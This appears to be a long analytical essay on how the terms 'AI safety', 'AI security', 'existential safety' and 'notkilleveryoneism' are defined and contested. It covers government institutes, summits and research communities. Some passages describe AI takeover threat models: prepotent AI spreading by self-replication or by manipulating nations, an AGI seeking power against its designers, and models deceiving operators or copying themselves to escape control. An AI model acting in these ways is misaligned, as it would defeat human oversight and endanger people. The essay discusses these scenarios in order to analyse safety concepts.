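Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that the term had always covered a mixture of issues and that the people who complained about its expansion were really trying to narrow it. Academics had first worked out what safe algorithms required, and "trust and safety" teams at technology companies had built on their work. She mentioned the mental health of young people, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers, and noted that work on these issues had some support from both parties, which partly answers the worry about politics. She and the philosopher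 Seth Lazar had argued in *Science* in 2023 that unchecked technology serves power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy, and that making advanced AI safe includes protecting those values.

Ordinary usage is a good argument for her position, whatever the history. People use the word "safe" when talking about anything that might hurt them. Someone who lost a home because of a faulty algorithm would expect that to count as a safety problem, even if few people died. Albergotti's comparison shows that one agency should not handle everything, but it doesn't refute this argument. The word "safety" already covers food, aircraft, medicines and workplaces, and the different agencies responsible for them don't dispute each other's use of it.

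Each side suspects the other of changing the meaning on purpose. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on AI bias were trying to broaden every term for work against extinction to kill that work. Krueger says people worried about extinction did the broadening to help their own cause. Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade only a small group used the phrase "AI safety", mainly for catastrophic risks, and that people who worked on bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in entirely separate fields. That supports Yudkowsky on the history of the phrase, but Nelson has the stronger case on the history of the work, much of which people did under other names.

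*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from safety science, the discipline behind the standards for cars and industrial equipment, which defines a system as safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Both sides of the dispute go beyond that definition, since unjust lending and the extinction of humanity by a superintelligence are both additions to it. A third addition is milder harm, such as anxiety or loneliness from talking to a chatbot. Safety assessments used to consider only severe psychological injury.

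This result depends largely on the starting point. Fearnley and Habli defend theirs partly on the practical ground that safety science has a clear and widely accepted definition. Someone who started from Yampolskiy's use of "AI safety" would find that the term covered superintelligence from the beginning. Still, their comparison gives reason to doubt that "safety" naturally means preventing extinction and that everything else is a later intrusion.

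Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion is good or bad overall, but they describe effects of both kinds. One benefit concerns the "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safe" could mean many things, the developer has to state which harms the argument covers, and for whom. However, John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, complained that the declaration of a 2023 summit on AI safety had stretched the word to "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli think such stretching has contributed to the quarrels within the field. Aguirre's advice to name the specific problem would help with both the safety cases and the quarrels, but it does not provide a name for the larger effort that includes all these problems.

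### AI safety and AI ethics

The quarrels are worst between people who say they work on AI safety and those who say they work on AI ethics. AI ethics mainly concerns harm from present-day systems, such as bias, loss of privacy, misinformation and energy use. Häggström retells a remark by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022. Aaronson had thought the terms were more or less synonyms until he learned that the two communities "despise each other".

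The main complaint from critics on the AI ethics side is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that is already happening. Häggström expected to find people in AI safety making the same complaint about AI ethics, but his impression was that nearly all the calls for the other side to be quiet came from AI ethics. His own sympathies are with AI safety, so readers may want to treat that impression with some caution.

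More attention for one field means less for the other only if the total amount of attention is fixed. Concern about extinction might instead make people more interested in AI's dangers generally. Häggström cites two preliminary studies that point this way. One found that several measures of attention and funding for AI ethics rose substantially through 2023, when two open letters put extinction in the news, though other events that year could explain the rise. In the other, an experiment, people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with AI ethics problems.

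Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the two groups to publish in the same places and AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Their case for a wider concept rests on the premise that where people draw a field's boundaries affects who works with whom. Two studies describe the current division.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, then had a language model check the results. That left 6,442 papers, of which about 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both.

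They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same side. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs with one author from each side, compared with 21.5% when they kept the network the same and assigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random.

The division is probably real, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. Roytburg and Miller stress that contact between the sides depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. With random labels, the figure is still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from the split between safety and ethics. They also report that removing the 100 best-connected authors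 reduced the share of chains through the top 1% to zero, but the same happened in both of their randomised comparisons. By their own count, 51% of the authors in the network had published work with keywords from both sides, which is hard to reconcile with two sealed communities.

The study also cannot show that the *names* keep people apart. Researchers write papers with people who share their topic, so any two topics would look more separate than randomly labelled groups do. A comparison with another pair of neighbouring fields would be more informative. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by vocabulary, so the two groups differ in wording by construction. Their data start in 2020, long after both names were in use, so they cannot compare collaboration before and after the names appeared. They suggest that the causes are social and institutional, but they did not test that.

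The other study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), looks at only one of the two communities. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues asked how people who work on AI safety form and maintain a community. They examined four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Its foundations include effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that the long-term future matters a great deal morally.

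Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left AI ethics out of this study, so it can't show what separates AI safety from AI ethics. It does suggest explanations that have nothing to do with the name. A student may join a reading group, get career advice from the same network, take a job that it recommends and spend evenings on its forums. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the community's causes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly describes researchers who built their own intellectual world outside the universities. People in such a world would mostly write papers with each other even if their field had a different name.

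The separation may also be older than the name "AI safety", which makes it harder to blame the name. Ahmed and colleagues date the community's beginnings to the early 2000s, when its members said "Friendly AI", well before "AI safety" became common. There is also a substantive disagreement that no label would remove. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic, has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story", and whether work on that risk is urgent or largely wasted depends on whether she is right.

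A shared name may still be useful. Krueger was a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, which has since changed its name. His fellow director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. The broad term gave both men a common description of their work. Krueger, however, sees the episode as an example of the dilution that led people to add the word "existential".

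### The seven cases

The three conceptions agree on hardly any of the seven cases. For the first five, the table shows whether preventing the event counts as AI safety under each conception. For the last two, it shows whether the outcome counts as success.

| Case | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Self-driving car crashes | Yes | No | Yes |
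| (b) Bank's model lends unfairly | Yes | No | Only with engineering methods |
| (c) AGI kills most people against its designers' wishes | Yes | Yes | Only with engineering methods |
| (d) AGI carries out a murderer's plan | Yes | Yes | Only with engineering methods |
| (e) Obedient AIs leave people without influence | Yes, as far as it is a harm | Yes, if the loss is permanent | Hardly |
| (f) Sealed AGI does nothing | Yes, while the box holds | Yes, while the box holds | Only if escape is unlikely enough |
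| (g) Nobody builds AGI | Partly | Largely | No clear answer |

The Engineering Conception gives so many conditional answers because it sorts research by method, while the cases describe events. Listing the ways a lending model could go wrong and estimating how likely each one is counts as safety engineering, but drafting a legal ban on discriminatory lending does not, although the ban may protect more people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of a machine that acts on its own goals, so case (c) may fall partly outside the methods that are supposed to define the field.

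Case (e) fits awkwardly under even the widest definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that research on distorted democracy and the private concentration of power clearly belongs to AI safety, but also that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm. Both points apply to case (e). People may be worse off, which is a harm. But even if the machines govern well and everyone lives in comfort, many people would object that nobody agreed to the arrangement, and the Safety Conception has no obvious place for that objection.

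If nobody ever builds AGI, as in case (g), most of the work is complete according to the Catastrophic Conception, apart from preventing whatever extreme harm less capable systems could cause. Much work remains according to the Safety Conception, because cars still crash and banks still lend unfairly. A safety engineer might not count a treaty against AGI as an achievement of the field, since it didn't make any system safer.

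The sealed AGI in case (f) is close to a success under all three definitions, as long as it stays in its box. Building it may have caused harm, for instance to the environment, and the Safety Conception would count that. None of the definitions counts the AGI's failure to cure any disease as a loss.

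## "AI safety" in government and public debate

Governments began to put "AI safety" into official names in 2023. Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November and used it to announce an AI Safety Institute, and the United States founded a similar institute. These two governments had done the most to spread the term, but both dropped it from their institutes' names in 2025. No later summit in the series has had "safety" in its title.

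### A wide definition and a narrow agenda

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley summit, acknowledged that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition and proposed "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, could affect one person or the whole world, and could be physical, psychological or economic. This definition is close to what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception.

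The summit's agenda was much narrower. It mainly covered two kinds of risk from "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. These were misuse, for example by someone who wants help with a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The officials thought that existing international bodies and national governments should deal with bias, misinformation and mass automation. The unfair loans of case (b) were therefore a safety problem by the officials' own definition, but not one they meant the summit to address.

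The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its passage on frontier AI covers the same two risks, misuse and loss of control. Tasioulas's complaint that the declaration used the word "safety" to cover nearly every value does not fit the passage that lists safety as one item alongside fairness, privacy and human rights. It fits the opening paragraph better, where the signatories want AI to be safe "in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The signatories also promised to work together through "future international AI Safety Summits".

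The new institute adopted more of the wide definition than the summit had. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it would test whether advanced models could help attackers, how they affected society, how well their safeguards held, and whether they might escape human control, for instance by deceiving their operators or copying themselves. The tests of social effects would cover discrimination, loss of privacy and psychological harm. The government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, also mentioned tools for checking training data for bias. Despite its name, the institute did not plan to certify any system as "safe".

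Nelson, who wanted "safety" to have a broad meaning, complained to Albergotti in 2024 that the British institute had tried to narrow it to technical issues with future AI. That description fits the summit's agenda but not the institute's plans, which were broader. The American institute had an even wider remit, which Albergotti described as ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

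### Summits without "safety" in the title

South Korea, the next host, dropped "safety" from the summit's title. The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) announced an "AI Seoul Summit" for May 2024, with safety still on the agenda, alongside innovation and the sharing of AI's benefits. The UK government reported that leaders at Seoul agreed to connect the new AI safety institutes in an international network.

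France made a sharper break by calling its February 2025 summit the "AI Action Summit". *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) quotes two reasons from Anne Bouverot, the French envoy for AI. She thought that "safety" made people focus on risks and held them back, which explains why the hosts dropped the word. They chose "action" because, after two summits, they also wanted to show that "you're not just meeting to meet". Safety became part of "Trust in AI", one of the summit's five themes.

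When the summit's title changed in Paris, its subject changed too. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, interpreted "action" as the adoption of AI. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the organisers had removed risk rather than just lowering its priority. Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the newly published International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. But France had not abandoned safety work. A week before the summit, it announced INESIA, its equivalent of an AI safety institute.

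The American vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris audience that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity". He then complained that conferences on new technology are often too risk-averse (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, The Spectator).

India held the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026. IndiaAI's *About the Summit* explains "impact" as a move from political statements to measurable results, particularly for developing countries, and lists "Safe and Trusted AI" as one of seven themes. Switzerland has chosen the title "Geneva AI Summit" for the June 2027 meeting, which leaves out any description of the meeting's purpose. A Swiss official gave neutrality as the reason in ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit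 2027* (2026) includes safe use among the summit's aims, but the official theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also got a new team to study criminal misuse of AI jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

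Engineers usually use "safety" for protection from harm that nobody intends, and "security" for protection from an adversary. If a dam might burst after heavy rain, that is a safety problem; if someone might blow it up, that is a security problem. The two require different calculations. An engineer may accept a fault that would matter by chance only once in ten million uses, but a saboteur will look for such faults and can exploit one whenever he likes.

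In 2023 the British government had defined AI safety to include deliberate harm, and AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack. Under those definitions, a terrorist asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen was a safety problem, while stealing the chatbot was a security problem. In 2025 the government began to classify the terrorist's request as a security problem too.

In the ordinary engineering sense, "security" fits case (d) best, because the AGI's user is a murderer. There is no adversary in the car crash of case (a), the unfair loans of case (b), or case (e), in which obedient AI systems gradually leave people without influence. Case (c) is harder to place. The AGI's designers may have no human enemies, but an AGI that seeks power against their wishes would search for weak spots much as a saboteur does. "Security" is arguably a better word than "safety" for defending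 against such an AGI, as long as officials remember that an adversary need not be a person. The sealed AGI of case (f) is secure only if nobody can open the box or steal what is in it. If nobody ever builds AGI, as in case (g), a security institute will still have plenty to do, because criminals can also use less capable models.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. That isn't quite right, because the institute had planned to test for four things, including effects on society such as discrimination, and the government now announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other programmes in his department dealt with bias.

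The letter also made clear that loss of control remained part of the work, which the announcement had left open. Ten days earlier, the government's examples had all involved people misusing AI. Kyle now cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and wrote that the country could not afford to ignore them. The AI Security Institute, now in the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI, and uses neither "safety" nor "security" in that description.

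Observers disagreed about what the old name had conveyed. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, "safety" had made many people think that the British and American institutes were preoccupied with extinction, when they worked on more immediate dangers. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the British change as part of a move away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue". The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the large AI companies, focused on the new name. It treated the British institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn toward military and national security uses of AI.

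### The American institute loses the word

On 3 June 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). This is an odd reason for the change, since much of CAISI's new remit is national security work.

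CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests their models for "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" could exclude the risk of losing control of future AI, because nobody can demonstrate in advance how a system more capable than any existing one would escape control. CAISI also compares American AI systems with those of rival countries, checks the rival systems for backdoors, and opposes foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

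The table compares what the two governments listed. A concern that is missing from a list is not necessarily forbidden.

| Concern | Britain, 2023 | Britain, 2025 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons and cyber-attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No, left to other programmes | Not listed |
| Psychological harm | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes, in Kyle's letter | Not listed |
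| Comparison with rival countries' AI | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a more favourable view, that the institute's core mission continues under a new name. The mission still includes tests for dangerous capabilities, but no longer the privacy and workforce issues that Albergotti found in the earlier mandate.

### "Safety" and "woke AI"

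The year before the American change, someone who attended the March 2024 meeting on the scope of "AI safety" warned that conservatives could come to hear the term as "woke AI". The attendee shared Albergotti's worry about mixing AI safety with political subjects such as content moderation. Mike Solana, a venture capital executive and critic of content moderation, had already called the confusion of terms deliberate and said that it helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff", meaning diversity programmes.

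Krueger thinks the warning came true. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have used the association with wokeness to dismiss widely shared worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He says early safety work on language models made this easier because much of it targeted racial and gender bias. He adds that later studies found models biased against conservatives, which should have made bias a concern for both parties. He isn't sure how well the tactic has worked, but credits it with some of the rebranding as "AI security".

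Official statements give this account some support. Vance's four priorities for AI included removing "ideological bias", according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). Lutnick complained of censorship. The British promise to stay out of "freedom of speech" also suggests this, because the institute's founding document had given it no work on free speech. The promise was probably meant to reassure people who suspected that "safety" meant policing what others say.

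There is stronger evidence, though, that "safety" had come to suggest timidity than that it suggested left-wing politics. None of these officials called AI safety "woke". Vance mainly complained about excessive caution, and Bouverot, who was not taking part in an American culture war, made a similar complaint.

### "Super Intelligence"

Republicans can still use the word "safety". On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. In it, the companies promise to develop their technology "safely" and refer to "a safe future for everyone", as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. They commit to internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls are meant to cover cyber,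 biological and chemical threats and to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* adds that Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety.

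On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official usage. He said the new term better reflected what the technology could do, and that "super" was the best and simplest word. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* points out that the order stretches an established term to cover today's systems.

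This decree dilutes the term "super intelligence". If the term covers software that assesses a loan, an official who wants to write about machines far more capable than people needs another word for them. Unlike "AI", the term also implies a contested judgement about how capable the technology already is. Other governments need not adopt the term. When the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that September, China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

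Although the summits dropped "safety" from their name, a report that came out of the Bletchley summit added it. The British government commissioned the report in 2023 as a "State of the Science" report. By 2024 it was called the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, and it has since become the International AI Safety Report. Krueger cites its index as a sign that "AI safety" still covers much more than extinction.

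### How the public hears these terms

No published poll or experiment seems to have compared how people react to "AI safety", "AI security" and "super intelligence". Kyle wrote that the new British name matched "public expectations", but his letter cited no survey. The experiment that Häggström described comes closest, but it varied the dangers people read about, not the names for them. Researchers could test the names directly by giving randomly chosen groups the same description of an institute under different names, then asking whether they would fund it and what they think it does. To check the claim about "woke AI", the researchers would also have to compare conservatives' answers with everyone else's.

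## "AI existential safety", "AI x-safety" and "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Andrew Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and David Krueger found the term "AI safety" too ambiguous for work on human extinction, so they wrote about "existential safety" instead. Their paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), examines how each of 29 areas of AI research might help humanity survive. "AI x-safety" is a short form of their term, and "AI notkilleveryoneism" is a blunter name for much the same work.

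### Why extinction got its own name

Critch explained the problem in a podcast interview that year, Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He said people who worried about extinction had been using "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. He wasn't sure this had been a mistake, because computer scientists had until recently found it hard to discuss any bad effects of their work. But by 2020 the euphemism was causing confusion. He had often heard people say that "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety", and he wondered what AI safety could be if it didn't include keeping AI-driven cars from crashing.

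He solved this by letting "AI safety" cover risks at every scale, from one person to a whole civilisation, and giving the extreme case its own name. Harding and Kirk-Giannini later defended a similarly broad definition of AI safety, but they object to the separate field that such a name encourages.

Critch also thought that existential safety differs from ordinary safety in more than scale. "Safety" usually means preventing acute harm, such as a crash, which happens at a particular place and time. Humanity could destroy itself over many years, through the combined effects of many AI systems, without any event that people would call an accident. Critch therefore thinks existential safety needs both safety in the usual sense and what is usually called "ethics", the principles that keep many parties from ruining things for each other.

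Critch and Krueger argue that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence. They say solutions to those systems' safety problems might carry over to more powerful systems, or might stop working and leave people with a false sense of security. They also say problems that people don't usually count as safety, such as unfairness, could become matters of survival once AI affects the whole world.

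To show how the broad term "AI safety" can hide existential risk, Critch suggested reading "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper about the cleaning robot, while pretending that existential risk is ridiculous. The paper still makes perfect sense, because it can be read as entirely about accidents like knocked-over vases. Critch meant this partly as praise, since a paper like that is acceptable to everyone. But he and Krueger wanted readers of their own report to keep extinction in mind, so the report returns to it repeatedly.

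### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger introduced the term "prepotent AI" so that their readers would not have to believe in AGI or superintelligence. AI is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should. People might still be able to steer the change, because altering its course does not count as stopping it.

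Critch and Krueger describe several ways in which AI could become prepotent. A system that was better at research and engineering than the world's top experts combined could expand its activities until people were as helpless against it as animals are against human industry. A system that copied itself very quickly could use up the Earth's resources before anyone could intervene. A virus can kill a far more intelligent host this way because it only has to overcome the immune system. Or a system might be good enough at manipulation to get whole nations to hand over their resources. They point out that one man's words did much to bring about the Holocaust.

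The concept does not depend on AGI or superintelligence, because a system like the virus needs to be good at only one thing, replicating fast. Critch and Krueger also do not assume, as Bostrom does, that the dangerous system is a rational agent with goals. Their "AI system" can be any collection of automated decision-makers, including many with different owners that compete with each other.

Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI "misaligned" only if humanity could not survive its deployment. A prepotent AI need not be deadly, but they think it is likely to be unless people make a great effort to prevent it. Their "human fragility argument" is that an arbitrary prepotent AI would probably be as deadly as an arbitrary planet. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and temperatures and air pressures within a narrow range, whereas engineers can already build machines that work under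 the ocean or on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore kill people but could leave the machines running.

The argument shows that an AI could be fatal to humans without being hostile to them, but its comparison with a planet is weak, because engineers who want to stay alive don't build machines at random. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much effort goes into preventing it, but they don't estimate how much would be enough.

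The concept is also not completely neutral on disputed forecasts. People who dismiss the idea of an AI takeover, as Yann LeCun does, would presumably also dismiss the idea of AI that nobody can stop. But "prepotent" avoids the dispute over what counts as general intelligence. Survival depends on whether people can still switch an AI off, which Jensen Huang left open when he announced that AGI had arrived.

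### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Many people who use the word "existential" mean more than extinction. Bostrom, who largely introduced the term "existential risk", applies it to anything that would permanently and drastically reduce the potential of intelligent life that originated on Earth. This includes a civilisation that never reaches technological maturity, or reaches it in a dismal and irreparable form.

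Critch told the Future of Life Institute that when he says "existential risk", he always means extinction. For other enormous harms, such as a permanent totalitarian regime, he prefers "societal scale risk". People disagree a great deal about which futures are as bad as extinction, but much less about whether any humans are left. He thought a precise term was especially important in computer science, where people have an "allergy" to anything vague. He also did not want people who work against permanent tyranny to fall out over whether it is worse than extinction.

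Three years later, Burden et al. defined AI existential safety more broadly, as preventing risks from AI that are "comparable to or greater than human extinction" in moral significance. Critch wanted the term to be clearer than "AI safety", but the two definitions disagree about what it covers. Working to prevent a permanent AI-run dictatorship counts as existential safety under Burden et al.'s definition but not under Critch's.

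The narrow definition is easier to apply, but it still has difficulties. If digital copies of human minds replaced every biological human, people would disagree about whether humanity was extinct. Critch and Krueger also mention a future in which people could prevent their extinction at every point but never do. They leave both possibilities aside.

The wide definition makes more sense for the name of a field, though clarity is a good reason for a research report to stick to extinction. Few people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity would be content if it kept humanity in permanent captivity instead, and much of the work that prevents extinction would also prevent captivity. Critch and Krueger themselves expect many methods for averting extinction to help against lesser global catastrophes.

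### From ARCHES to the AI Safety Index

Krueger later wrote more bluntly, in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, that people popularised "AI existential safety" to fight the dilution of "AI safety". Having two labels let Krueger and his fellow director Yarin Gal show how their concerns differed, since Gal accepted only "AI safety".

Shorter forms appeared almost at once. Critch and Krueger abbreviated "existential safety for artificial intelligence" to "ESAI" in one part of their report. Critch (2020) used "existential safety" in the title of *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* and wrote about reducing "AI x-risk" in the text. Krueger also shortened "existential" to "x" in his 2021 doctoral thesis, where he used "x-safety" and wrote that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to x-safety. He now calls the people who share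 his concern the "AI x-safety" community.

*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post by someone who had heard Critch's interview, gives an example of how a separate name can help. The writer admitted to confusing safety with existential safety and assuming that solving the alignment problem would prevent any existential catastrophe from AI. With separate names for the goal and the method, the writer could ask whether alignment was enough for existential safety, and concluded that it might not be. This is weak evidence because it comes from one enthusiastic listener, but the mistake is easy to make.

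The Future of Life Institute uses the term in a regular public ranking of AI companies. In July 2026, its *AI Safety Index* graded nine companies in six areas, including "Current Harms" and "Existential Safety". Critch had asked for this arrangement, with existential safety as one part of AI safety in the broad sense. For "Existential Safety", a panel of experts assessed each company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of models in internal use, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

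Existential safety was the industry's weakest area. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. Anthropic got a C+ overall and a B+ for sharing information, so a single grade for "AI safety" would have hidden how badly even the leading company did on existential safety. The heading is not new, as the United Nations University listed "Existential Safety Strategy" among the areas in the 2024 edition.

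The Index is weaker evidence that the term has spread beyond its first users, because Krueger was one of the seven panellists. The Future of Life Institute also defines the area by "future AI systems that could match or exceed human capabilities", which brings back the assumption that Critch and Krueger tried to avoid. An AI that spread like a virus but could not do most of what people can do might be prepotent and still fall outside that definition.

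### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

The earliest easily found dated use of "AI notkilleveryoneism" is in a post that MIRI published on 21 March 2023, about "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem" that its writer thought had gone largely unrecognised. The word is probably older, since the writer explained it only by adding "alignment" in brackets. By 10 May it was the title of a blog post, *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (2023), whose author was pleased that people could suddenly discuss the danger openly.

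The word in brackets suggests that the term was coined because "alignment" no longer referred only to keeping a superintelligence from killing people. A year later, Yudkowsky complained to Albergotti that other researchers kept broadening every name for this work, which supports this reading. "Notkilleveryoneism" is harder to broaden, since a company would look foolish if it claimed that a more polite chatbot was progress in it.

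One objection to "notkilleveryoneism" is that it suits only people who expect AI to kill everyone. Someone can think an AI takeover is likely and might kill a billion people, but still expect many others to survive. The AI might care about people a little, or have something to gain from keeping some alive, and doing so might take almost none of its resources. A diplomat who works to prevent nuclear war would not describe her job as "not killing everyone" if she thought half of humanity would survive one.

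Defenders of the word can reply that a name may refer to the worst outcome without predicting it. Fire safety officers don't expect every building to burn down. This is a fair answer for people who consider extinction possible but unlikely. But listeners will probably still take the name as a forecast, and may feel misled when they hear that the speaker expects survivors.

The word "notkilleveryoneism" is also too narrow. If an AI took over the world and kept a few thousand people in a zoo, it would not have killed everyone, but hardly anyone would call that a success. *AI Notkilleveryoneism* remarks that it still feels weird to talk about stakes higher than the death of all humans.

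The meaning of "notkilleveryoneism" is hard to dilute partly because the word is a joke, which is also why no government will name an institute after it. Muehlhauser's complaint that "Friendly AI" sounded whimsical applies even more to this name.

### Objections to "existential safety"

"AI existential safety" takes about twice as long to say as "AI safety", and people tend to shorten long names. According to Krueger, people now often use "AI safety" as shorthand for "AI x-safety", though it still covers many other concerns. The longer name therefore competes with the ambiguous one it was meant to replace. "X-safety" is short enough, but outsiders are even less likely to understand it. The researcher Richard Ngo prefers "AGI safety", which is also short but again defines the work in terms of AGI.

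Outsiders have trouble with the word "existential". An AFP report on the 2026 Index, which appeared as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, put the word in quotation marks. Its example of an existential threat was "pursuing models that reach human-level intelligence", and it never mentioned extinction. A reader could easily conclude that human-level intelligence is itself the threat. Fortune (2025) was clearer about the previous edition, explaining that companies were chasing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely. People who use the term could avoid most of this confusion by adding "that is, preventing human extinction", but they would have to add it every time.

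A more serious worry is that the name puts off researchers whose work would help. Critch roughly described to the Future of Life Institute how machine learning researchers had reacted to him. Some asked how he could worry about extinction when robots couldn't fold laundry. Others said progress was so fast that anything might happen, and some thought machines would inevitably replace humanity. He guessed that at least 30% acknowledged the danger in some way, but that fewer than one in ten wanted to do anything about it.

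Critch and Krueger tried to make it easy for sceptics to take part. They did not argue that extinction is likely, and Critch said he was happy to have readers who put the chance at 30%, 1% or far lower. Researchers also don't have to adopt the label to contribute. Many of the 29 areas are pursued for reasons unrelated to extinction, and someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks can publish the results under "transparency".

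That reply works only for research that people have other reasons to do. Critch expects companies to pay for whatever makes their products work, including getting a single AI system to do what its user wants. He is more worried about problems that are difficult and unprofitable, such as getting AI systems from different countries and companies to cooperate. If he is right, the researchers who avoid the word "existential" are unlikely to end up doing the most neglected work by accident. People have to choose that work because of the danger, and a name that mentions the danger helps them find each other.

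The name also leaves out the benefits of AI. Critch and Krueger begin their report with benefits such as less poverty and faster medical research, and point out that an extinct humanity would never enjoy them. They deliberately left it to others to decide what makes AI "beneficial". Humanity has to be able to survive for AI to benefit all of it, but survival doesn't guarantee that anyone benefits. People also disagree more about what is good for them than about whether they want to go extinct. Leaving out benefits is therefore reasonable in a name for preventing catastrophe, but it would be a serious fault in a name for the overarching project.

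### The seven cases

The car crash of case (a) and the unfair loans of case (b) are not existential safety problems, although research on them may be useful. A car that learned to drive on dry roads should notice when it starts to rain and pull over if it can't cope, and a society full of AI will need a similar ability to handle new conditions. Critch doubted that extra work on this problem would do much for human survival, since companies like Uber have to solve it anyway. He also asked people worried about extinction not to get angry with those who study smaller harms, such as unfair loans. He said both groups were up against a habit of describing only the benefits of technology.

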